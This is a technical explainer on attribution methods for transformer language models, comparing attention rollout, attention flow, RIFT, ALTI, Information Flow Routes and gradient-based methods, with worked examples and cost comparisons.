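# Forward-only information-flow attribution in transformers: how it works, what it costs, and why its scores are not tied to the output

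## What attribution asks, and what one forward pass provides

Attribution scores each part of a neural network's input, or each of its internal components, for its contribution to a particular output. Typically, a language model answers a question about a long document, and someone wants to know which words in the document the answer depended on. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) pose this question for models that work from collections of documents, PDF files and web pages, which nobody is likely to reread in full to check one answer.

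Forward-only attribution methods get their scores from a single ordinary run of the model, so they need little compute. But many of them score how information moved inside the network without using the word the model went on to produce. Published test results are mixed on whether this makes them less precise than methods that need more compute.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that mentions a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them is the answer. A useful attribution gives weight to that phrase as well as to the names, and it separates words that supported the answer from words that counted against it.

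Attribution scores are hard to check because they concern what the model relied on, which may differ from what a careful reader would have relied on. If a method gives "the author of the play" a score near zero, the method may have missed the phrase, or the model may have picked the more famous name without using it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, or either from artefacts of altering the input. Researchers call the degree to which scores match what the model relied on *faithfulness*. Despite this difficulty, they usually test it by changing the input and observing the output.

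### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This description of them follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen.

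Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from this and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on this position alone. The final vector at a position is therefore the sum of the embedding and what each block added there.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a similarity score with each position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax then converts these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}^h$, which are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies the state at each source position $j$ by two learned matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, and takes the weighted sum of the results.

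A feed-forward block multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the block's neurons. Many recent models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which one set of entries gates another. Before each block, the model normalises the state, dividing it by a measure of its size to keep its entries in a workable range.

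After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's column is called its unembedding direction, and the dot product of the normalised state with that column is the token's logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Attribution methods that explain the output usually explain a logit, a probability, or the sum of the log-probabilities of a run of generated tokens, called the target span.

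### Splitting attention by source

The output of an attention block at position $i$ is a sum over heads $h$ and source positions $j$:

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^h \, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised state at position $j$. Each term is a vector that belongs to one head and one source token, and the terms add up to the block's output with nothing left over. (Some models add a constant bias vector, which belongs to no source.) For forward-only methods this is the basic material, because an ordinary run of the model produces every number in it.

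The split is exact if we hold the attention weights and the layer normalisation fixed at the values they took in that run. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe this as treating the weights as "prediction-specific constants". Each contribution is then a linear function of the state it came from. Both must be fixed for this to hold, because the weights depend on the states at $i$ and at all the sources, and the normalisation divides each state by a number computed from that same state.

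Freezing the attention weights leaves out how they would change if the text changed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a head gives weight 0.9 to one source token and 0.1 to another, and that multiplying their states by the two matrices gives the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 4). The contributions are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.4), and the head's output is (0.9, 0.4). If the first token is removed, the second gets all of the weight, because the weights must sum to one. The head's output is then (0, 4), ten times the (0, 0.4) one would expect from the split. The split correctly describes what the head added up in the original run but is a poor guide to what the head would do on different text.

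Feed-forward blocks are harder to split by source token. Their output is exactly a sum over neurons, but the nonlinear function acts on a state that already mixes several source tokens, so the output cannot be split exactly by source. A method can leave the block whole, as Ferrando and Voita do, or use a linear approximation.

### Where the scores can come from

The first possible source is the record of a single forward pass: the residual stream at each layer, the attention weights, the vectors in the sum above and the logits. The pass is fast even for long answers, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process all the positions together once the text exists. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which scores tokens by following attention through a chain of reasoning, needs only one additional forward pass over the generated text, and that pass takes little time compared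 with generation.

Memory is harder to manage because each head has about 12.5 million attention weights for a text of 5,000 tokens, and the number grows with the square of the text's length. Software can avoid storing them all by recomputing small blocks of weights when it needs them. Liang and colleagues do this to keep the extra memory of their method, which is not forward-only, proportional to the length of the text.

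Gradients are the second source. A backward pass starts from one output number, such as the logit of the answer token, and works back through the network to find how fast that number would change with each entry of each embedding. The simplest score multiplies this gradient by the embedding itself:

$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x) \cdot x_i$$

Here $f_w$ is the output score of token $w$ and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. This method, called gradient times input, takes one forward and one backward pass. In its plain form, the software must keep every layer's activations until the backward pass has used them.

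Its best-known weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, although $x$ is responsible for the function's entire rise from 0 to 1. The same thing can happen in a language model when several pieces of evidence have already pushed a probability close to one.

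Integrated gradients is their remedy. It takes a baseline input $x'$, for text usually a set of all-zero embeddings, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, da$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method must compute the gradient many times. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient steps enough in most of their applications and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attribution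 for a single 5,000-token generation can take more than ten hours.

The method also depends on choices. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that the axioms single out integrated gradients only after the class of methods and the path have been fixed.

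Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backward from the output, but it replaces the derivative with rules for dividing up credit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the contributions in each layer as summing to the logit of the prediction. The early rules did not suit attention, so *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced new ones. Where the model multiplies attention weights by value vectors, the rule gives half of the credit to each factor. Credit passes through a normalisation step unchanged, because a naive linear approximation there would lose almost all of it to a constant term. The method uses a first-order approximation for the softmax. The whole procedure can run in a single backward pass as gradient times input with altered local derivatives, a formulation that *Transformer Is Inherently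 a Causal Learner* (2026) adopts. The drawback of such rules is that they depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks with identical outputs on every input can receive different scores from relevance propagation.

The third source is running the model again on altered inputs. One method removes a token, runs the model, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. This needs no gradients or stored activations, but it takes one forward pass per token, or 5,000 passes for a 5,000-token document. Removing tokens one at a time also misses duplicated evidence, because if the document states a fact twice, deleting either statement may change nothing. Shapley values address this by averaging over the orders in which tokens could enter the text, but they take much more computation. Wang and colleagues built their search procedure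 partly to reduce that computation. Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network. It replaces one internal activation with the corresponding one from another input and measures the change in the output, again using one forward pass per replacement. With all these methods, the output may change simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

| Source of the scores | Passes for one target | Memory beyond an ordinary run |
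|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | One forward | The activations the method uses; quadratic in length if it stores all attention weights |
| Gradient times input | One forward, one backward | Activations of all layers |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward pairs | As for one gradient, if the steps run in turn |
| AttnLRP with checkpointing | Two forward, one backward | Grows with the square root of the number of layers |
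| Deleting one token at a time | One forward per token | Practically none |

Checkpointing, in the fourth row, means discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. The figures for AttnLRP and deletion come from Achtibat and colleagues. Recent methods also combine the sources. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) runs the model forward once, then carries the answer token's unembedding direction backward through a linearised copy of the network to find which direction at each earlier point would have raised that token's logit. Liang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt and on a masked one, then use one reverse pass to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens. The scores are signed and add up to the measured difference.

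### Two separate properties

A method is *forward-only* if it computes its scores from the activations of one ordinary forward pass, with no backward pass and no further runs of the model. A method has *output grounding* if it defines a score by an effect on an output quantity, such as the logit or log-probability of the token to be explained, however it computes that score. "Output grounding" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, but the literature has several related expressions. Achtibat and colleagues object that attention is not "class-specific", and Jantsch and colleagues describe their own approach as "target-centric".

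Gradient methods and deletion have output grounding more or less automatically, because both require choosing an output number to differentiate or watch. Forward-only methods don't require that choice. Information Flow Routes, for instance, scores a connection by how close one vector is to the sum it is part of, a calculation that doesn't require the unembedding matrix.

A forward-only method can still produce scores tied to the output. Direct logit attribution takes the vector that a head or feed-forward block added at the last position and computes its dot product with the unembedding direction of the predicted token. With the final normalisation held fixed, the result is that component's direct contribution to the logit. The calculation uses a single forward pass, and its score is in units of the output. It omits every indirect effect, where an early component changes the answer by changing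 what later layers compute. Jantsch and colleagues note that this makes the method least informative in the early layers, which is a serious gap if the aim is to trace the answer back to words in a document.

Output grounding does not guarantee a good score. In the saturation example, gradient times input refers to the right quantity but still gives the only input a score of zero. A forward-only score without output grounding could do better in practice if the vectors that make up most of a state also tend to determine the answer. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

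## Tracing through attention weights: all paths or the strongest path

The simplest forward-only scores use nothing but attention weights. Since only attention carries information between positions, whatever an answer took from an earlier word must have passed along some chain of these weights. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove a precise version of this for small changes. If $\hat h_s$ is the normalised state at position $s$ and $o_t$ is the output of a head at a later position $t$, then

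$$\left\| \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat h_s} \right\| \le \alpha_{ts}\, c_{ts}$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight that $t$ gives to $s$, and $c_{ts}$ depends on the head's learned matrices and the vectors involved. A change at $s$ can alter what the head copies from $s$, or it can alter how much attention $s$ receives. Both effects are proportional to $\alpha_{ts}$, so a head that gives $s$ no weight passes on nothing from $s$, to first order.

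### Attention rollout

When a head in layer 10 attends to position 7, it draws on a state that already contains information from several words, so that layer's weights alone can't trace the information back to the text. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of following attention back through all the layers to the input.

Both methods treat the model as a graph with one node for each position after each layer. An edge joins position $j$ to position $i$ in the next layer if $i$ can attend to $j$. To weight the edges, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over the heads of layer $\ell$, which gives a matrix $A^\ell$. To represent the residual stream, they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result:

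$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^\ell + I\right)$$

Half of each position's weight stays at that position, and the other half is divided according to its attention weights, so each row still sums to one. The equal split is a simplifying assumption, applied to every layer regardless of how much the attention block added there.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together:

$$R = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$$

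The entry $R_{ts}$ is the score of source token $s$ for target position $t$. It is a sum over every path from $s$ to $t$, where each path contributes the product of its edge weights. It is also the probability that a random walk starting at $t$ after the last layer ends at $s$. At each layer on the way down, the walk stays at its current position with probability one half and otherwise jumps to a position drawn according to the attention weights.

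Take three tokens and two layers, and let each token attend equally to all the tokens it can see, including itself. Then both layers have the same matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $W^2$ is 23/72, 17/72, 32/72. Token 1 scores 6/72 higher than token 2, although the last token attends to both equally in both layers. Half of this gap arises because token 1 can also reach token 3 through token 2, while token 2 has no path through token 1. The other half arises because token 1 attends only to itself, so its weight on itself in each layer is 1, compared with 3/4 for token 2.

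This bias did not show up in the original experiments, which used encoders, where every token can attend to the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. The final layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and all the correlations were below 0.15. They warned in their conclusion that both methods would favour the first tokens in decoders, which generate text and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

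### Attention flow

Attention flow, the other method, uses the same graph but treats each edge weight as a capacity, the most that can flow along that edge. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from it to the target position without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity, so the total flow can be less than the sum of what each path could carry alone.

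In the three-token example, each path from token 1 or token 2 can carry 1/6. Token 1 has three paths and token 2 has two, and none of them share an edge, so their flows are 1/2 and 1/3. The last token has a flow of 2/3. Token 1's advantage over token 2 is slightly larger than under rollout.

Flow did about as well as rollout in the verb experiment (0.70) but requires far more computation. Abnar and Zuidema give its complexity as $O(L^2 n^4)$ for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $O(L n^2)$ for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

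Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, keep the flow calculation but change the capacities. They differentiate the model's output with respect to each attention weight, multiply the weight by this gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads. An edge then has a large capacity only if it carried attention and slightly more attention there would have raised the output. This ties the scores to the output, but the gradient needs a backward pass, so the method is no longer forward-only. On encoders that classify IMDB film reviews, masking the highest-scoring words lowered the predicted probability by 0.498 on average, compared with 0.313 when the capacities were attention weights alone. The drop was also larger with the new capacities on the other four data sets, but by a smaller margin.

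Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also fix a mathematical flaw that appears when one calculation covers all the input tokens. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) give a simple case in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, but only 0.5 can leave the third. Any division of that 0.5 between the two tokens is equally good, so their individual scores are arbitrary. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a logarithmic penalty that grows as the flow on an edge nears zero or the edge's capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution. Metzger and colleagues run a separate calculation for each token, so there is no shared total to divide.

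### Why early tokens score highly

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the preference for early tokens grows with depth in products of causal attention matrices without the residual term. Under mild conditions on the size of the learned matrices, all of the weight moves to the first token as layers are added, whatever the text contains. An early token influences the target directly and also through every token in between, and softmax never sets any of these connections to exactly zero.

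The residual term slows the drift toward the start of the text but doesn't stop it. In the random walk, a jump can go back toward the start but never forward. If attention is uniform, a jump roughly halves the expected distance to the first token. The walk jumps half of the time, so each layer reduces the expected distance by about a quarter. After 28 layers, a walk that began 1,000 positions after the first token ends, on average, about a third of a position after it. This result under uniform attention shows that the score has a strong built-in bias toward early tokens, although real attention is far from uniform.

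Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, explain the preference by counting paths. Over $L$ layers, the number of paths from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 28-layer model, the token directly before the target has 28 paths to it, and one 100 positions away has roughly $3 \times 10^{27}$. Their Proposition 1 works out what this does to each score if every edge has the same weight $c$:

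- Rollout equals $c^L N(s,t)$, since every path contributes $c^L$. This grows like $(t-s)^{L-1}$, a polynomial of degree 27 in a 28-layer model.
- Attention flow equals $c\,(t-s+1)$ and so grows linearly with distance. One path can go through each position between the source and the target, stay there through the middle layers, and share no edge with the others.

Jin and colleagues call the proposition a "structural null", meaning the pattern that the graph's shape produces when the weights carry no information. It does not describe a real model, where the weights in each row must sum to one and some are much larger than others.

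For flow, they have a further argument that does apply to real attention. Everything that arrives at the target must come in through the last layer's edges, and a source can use only those that start at its own position or later. The flow from $s$ is therefore at most

$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} W_L(t,j)$$

In one of their models, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the flow equalled this limit exactly. A token's score is then a running total of the last layer's weights, counted back from the target. The total increases with every step towards the start of the text, so the order of the scores depends only on position, not on the words. Across their three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the scored tokens in exact order from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 test prompts. It followed position less closely in a Llama model.

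Rollout can also favour tokens near the target, as the last token's large score in the example shows. Jin and colleagues computed rollout on only the first few layers of two models and found that after two layers it favoured tokens near the target (a rank correlation of 0.59 with closeness), but with all 28 layers it favoured early ones (−0.66).

### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising the scores by how many tokens each position can see. Metzger and colleagues similarly divide flow by a count of positions, chosen so that every source gets the same score in a graph with equal edges. Dividing by $t-s+1$ achieves this, by Jin and colleagues' proposition. It also equalises the scores in the three-token example, where tokens 1 and 2 both get 1/6.

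Normalising the flow may not help much in a deep model. If the flow is a running total of the last layer's weights, dividing by the number of terms gives the average weight of all the tokens from $s$ to the target. This removes the early-token trend, but the weight of $s$ itself is only a small part of the average. Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow, so their results do not show how well a normalised version would do.

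Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, change the equal split between attention and the residual stream. They replace it with a share $\lambda_\ell$ for attention that they measure in each layer:

$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X_\ell\| + \|\text{Attn}_\ell\| - \|X_{\ell-1}\|}{2\,\|X_\ell\|}$$

Here $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$ are the states before and after the attention block, and $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is what the block added. If the block adds little, the share is small and the walk mostly stays where it is. With a share of 0.1 in every layer, for instance, the walk from the earlier calculation would end about 240 positions after the first token instead of a third of a position.

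They compared the resulting position profiles with the average size of the gradient at each position. Over 30 combinations of model and data set, the average distance between the two profiles was 0.60 of the text's length for the equal split and 0.09 for the measured shares. Leaving out the residual stream gave 0.62, only slightly worse than the equal split. All three rules used the same attention matrices, so the improvement comes from the shares.

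This is good evidence that one half is the wrong number, but weaker evidence about attribution. The profiles show a position's average influence over many texts, so they cannot show whether rollout with measured shares would find the right word in a particular document. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of the text, so a score with no position preference would also be wrong on average.

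### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues stop adding up paths. Their method, RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), treats each edge as an electrical conductor. It uses the same matrices as rollout, with the equal split, and gives an edge of weight $w$ the resistance $1/w$. The resistance of a path is the sum over its edges, and the score of a token is the inverse of the lowest resistance among its paths to the target:

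$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left( \min_{P:\, s \to t} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{W_\ell(j_\ell, j_{\ell-1})} \right)^{-1}$$

where $j_0 = s, j_1, \dots, j_L = t$ are the positions that path $P$ visits. Every path has exactly $L$ edges, so when all edges are equal every token gets the same score, however many paths it has.

Checking all $3 \times 10^{27}$ paths would be impossible, but dynamic programming finds the best one without doing so. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to the target. After the last layer it is zero at the target and infinite everywhere else. The algorithm then works down through the layers:

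$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j} \left[ \frac{1}{W_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i) \right]$$

The best path from $j$ is one edge followed by the best path from wherever that edge leads, so the result is exact. Each layer requires one comparison for each pair of positions, so the running time is $O(LT^2)$ for $L$ layers and $T$ tokens. A single sweep scores every token, and it took a few milliseconds on the paper's prompts.

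In the three-token example, the values above the first layer are 6, 6 and 1.5 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. A path from token 1 can stay there and then jump to token 3 (1 + 6 = 7), go through token 2 (4 + 6 = 10), or jump to token 3 first and stay there (6 + 1.5 = 7.5). The lowest total is 7. For token 2, the lowest total is 4/3 + 6, or about 7.33.

| Score for the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
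|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| Attention flow | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Attention flow divided by $t-s+1$ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| RIFT | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.333 |

The two tokens now score almost alike. The small remaining difference comes from token 1 keeping all of its own weight, an advantage RIFT does not remove. The near-tie is due partly to using one path and partly to adding resistances, which makes the weakest edge dominate. Here both tokens have the same weakest edge. If we took the single best path but multiplied its weights, as rollout does, the scores would be 1/6 and 1/8, the first a third higher than the second. Jin and colleagues also describe a "widest path" score that uses only the weakest edge, which would make the tokens exactly equal.

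In practice, the best path from the token that held the answer had a single jump in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the data set. It stayed at the token's own position for some layers, moved once to the target position and remained there. Staying costs between 1 and 2 per layer, while a jump with average attention weight $a$ costs $2/a$. If one head out of sixteen gives the token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, the average is about 0.056 and the jump costs about 36, comparable to staying put through all the other layers of a 28-layer model. RIFT therefore roughly measures the strongest direct attention from the target position to the token, with some adjustment for the rest of the path.

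### Whether one path should reflect influence

If attention weights stay fixed and we ignore the rest of the model, influence is linear and equals the sum over all paths, which is what rollout computes. By that reasoning, RIFT leaves out most of the influence, and it is not obvious that a single path should predict anything. Jin and colleagues reply that the sum includes a huge number of weak paths from early tokens, which add up to a position effect. They suggest that content travels along a few strong paths, citing earlier findings that a small number of dedicated heads do much of the copying and retrieval in language models. A sum of resistances favours strong paths because a single edge of weight 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

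They present this explanation as "a hypothesis, not a proof", and the caveat matters because they found the single-path score while exploring the data and explained it afterwards. They had expected effective resistance to work, which is the resistance of the whole network when current spreads over all paths at once, but it followed position almost as closely as attention flow did. They then fixed their procedure before testing the single-path score on new prompts, where its rank correlation with the effect of replacing tokens was between 0.52 and 0.68. This supports the score as a predictor on short prompts with one-token answers. It does not show that the information took the path RIFT identifies, and they did not test this by intervening on the layer where the jump occurs.

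Changing how paths are combined also leaves the edges unchanged. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can attend heavily to text without using it, and that text with a small attention weight can decide the output. In their inequality, the difference comes from $c_{ts}$, which no score built from attention weights alone includes. RIFT would give a strong edge to a delimiter that attracts a lot of attention and contributes nothing, just as rollout would give it a large share. Jin and colleagues tried weighting the edges by the size of the vectors that attention copies, but this did not improve RIFT overall and slightly lowered its correlations on Wikipedia text.

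## Scoring connections by closeness of vectors: ALTI and Information Flow Routes

A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to a head's output than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5, but attention rollout scores the first connection nine times as high.

### From weights to vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring a source token by the length of the weighted vector that the head adds. Leaving out bias terms, the score is

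$$\left\| \alpha_{ij}^h \, f^h(x_j) \right\|_2, \qquad f^h(x_j) = x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

The correction matters most for tokens with little content. In the encoder BERT, heads often give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector tends to be short where its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words), so it adds little to the sum. A head's weights must sum to one, so they cannot all be zero, but putting a large weight on a very short vector has much the same effect. BERT also appears to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

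Kobayashi and colleagues tested a German-to-English translation model by pairing each English word with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent for weights and 25.0 per cent for lengths. Lengths did better, but the test measures whether attention matches words with their translations, not whether the model's output depended on them.

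Attention is only one of the terms that make up a position's new state. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the calculation to the residual stream and layer normalisation. It divides the length of the contribution from other tokens by the combined length of that contribution and the position's own. In BERT-base, this share averages 97.1 per cent when calculated from attention weights alone, 48.6 per cent with rollout's equal split, and 18.8 per cent with the whole attention block included. The last figure is so much lower mainly because the vectors in the residual stream are much longer than those that attention adds. This agrees with Herasimchyk and colleagues' finding that one half is the wrong share for attention.

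### Comparing each part with the sum

Scoring by length ignores direction. If a head adds (−3, 0) to a state of (5, 0), its vector has three-eighths of the two vectors' combined length, but it supplied none of the (2, 0) that results. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) addressed this with ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which compares each vector with the sum it is part of.

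The ALTI paper gives two reasons for not scoring connections by vector length. The first is that the states of different tokens tend to point in similar directions, whereas the vectors that make up those states are much more spread out, especially in the early layers. A long vector may therefore point away from the state it helped to form. The second is that a few coordinates in these models have extremely large values, which dominate the usual Euclidean length because it squares each coordinate. If one entry of a 768-entry state is 100 and the rest are 1, the large entry accounts for 93 per cent of the squared length but only 12 per cent of the sum of absolute values. ALTI uses the sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm and written $\|\cdot\|_1$.

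For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the proximity of a part $z_j$ is

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1\right)$$

and its importance is its share of the total proximity:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Proximity measures how much closer $z_j$ is to $y$ than the zero vector is. If $z_j$ is further away, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero.

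For example, the three parts $z_1 = (3, 0)$, $z_2 = (1, 2)$ and $z_3 = (0, -1)$ sum to $y = (4, 1)$, which has an L1 norm of 5.

- For $z_1$, the remainder $y - z_1$ is (1, 1), with norm 2, so the proximity is 3.
- For $z_2$, the remainder is (3, −1), with norm 4, so the proximity is 1.
- For $z_3$, the remainder is (4, 2), with norm 6. The difference is −1, which becomes 0.

The importances are 75, 25 and 0 per cent. The explanation therefore omits the third part, even though that part cancelled half of what $z_2$ added to the second coordinate. Without it, the sum would have been (4, 2).

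The formula scores each part one coordinate at a time. Where the sum has a positive value $y_k$, a part with a value between 0 and $y_k$ scores its full value. A part larger than $y_k$ scores $y_k$ minus the excess, and a part with the opposite sign scores minus its size. The proximity is the total of these scores over all coordinates, or zero if the total is negative. In the example, $z_2$ scores 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, where it supplied 2 towards a total of 1. The score of $z_2$ is therefore lowered by an overshoot that $z_3$ corrected, and $z_3$ gets no credit for the correction.

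Ferrando and colleagues tested the scoring rule separately from the rest of the method. They multiplied each kind of score through the layers in the same way, deleted the words that came out highest, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. These are the results for BERT, where a larger fall is better:

| Score for each connection | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) | Verb agreement |
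|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with the equal split | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Vector length | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Proximity with Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| Proximity with L1 distance | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing length with proximity, and the choice of norm matters much less. The norm mattered more in RoBERTa, a related encoder, where the fall on IMDB was 0.266 with L1 and 0.203 with Euclidean distance. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain from proximity is due to direction, because proximity also removes negative contributions, which lengths count as positive.

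### ALTI: multiplying through the layers

ALTI applies proximity to the attention block, including the residual stream and normalisation. For each source token, it first adds up the vectors from all heads. The position's own token also gets the residual vector. The importances of all the source tokens for position $i$ form row $i$ of a matrix $C^\ell$, and ALTI multiplies the matrices together:

$$R = C^L C^{L-1} \cdots C^1$$

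ALTI uses the rollout calculation with better edge weights. It also measures the residual stream's share at each position and layer instead of fixing it at one half.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on encoders. In a decoder, multiplying the layer matrices would still shift scores towards early tokens, as it does in rollout, but the shift would be slower if attention's share were small.

ALTI leaves out feed-forward blocks. These blocks don't move information between positions, so ALTI misses no paths by omitting them, but they can strengthen what a state holds from one token and weaken what it holds from another. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that attention-based scores are incomplete for this kind of reason. It proposes Value Zeroing, which replaces a token's value vector with zeros and measures the change in the output of the whole encoder layer, including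 the feed-forward block. This requires recomputing part of the model for each token, so the method is not forward-only.

### Information Flow Routes, step by step

Information Flow Routes (IFR) takes its scoring rule from ALTI, but its output is a subgraph of the model's connections instead of a matrix of token scores. Ferrando and Voita represent the model as a graph with two nodes per position in each layer, one for the state after the attention block and one for the state after the feed-forward block. The method then works from the top of the model to the bottom:

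1. Run the model once on the text and store the activations.
2. Treat each layer normalisation as a linear map. With the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ held at its value from the run, the normalised state is $xL + \beta$, where the matrix $L$ subtracts the mean, divides by $\sigma(x)$ and applies the learned scaling.
3. Start from the final state at the position that predicts the token of interest, before the unembedding matrix.
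4. Split this state into the two vectors that form it, the state before the feed-forward block and the block's output. Compute the importance of each.
5. Split the state before the feed-forward block into the residual vector from the previous layer and one vector $\alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)$ for every head $h$ and source position $j$, with $f^h(x_j) = x_j L W_V^h W_O^h$. Ferrando and Voita call these connections sub-edges. Compute the importances of all the sub-edges and the residual vector together, so that they sum to one.
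6. Drop every connection whose importance is below a threshold $\tau$, and rescale the others so that they sum to one again. Then add up the sub-edges from the same source position across heads.
7. Move to each lower state that still has a connection to the ones above, and repeat from step 4 until the trace reaches the token embeddings.

Suppose in step 6 the residual vector has an importance of 60 per cent, one sub-edge has 25 per cent, and fifteen others have 1 per cent each. With $\tau = 0.03$, the method removes the fifteen and rescales the other two to about 71 and 29 per cent. If five of the fifteen came from the same token through different heads, that token loses a combined importance of 5 per cent, which would have passed the threshold if the method had added up the heads first. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant difference in their experiments between applying the threshold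 before and after adding up the heads.

IFR applies the threshold to each connection separately, relative to the state it leads into, so its results can differ from those of ALTI's product. If a path passes through three connections of 5 per cent each, ALTI multiplies them and gives the path a score of about 0.0001. With $\tau = 0.04$, IFR keeps all three, and the graph includes the path. A thousand weak paths can add up to a large score under ALTI, but IFR may keep none of them. A connection in an IFR graph therefore made up a noticeable part of the state it leads into, but its share of the final state may be tiny.

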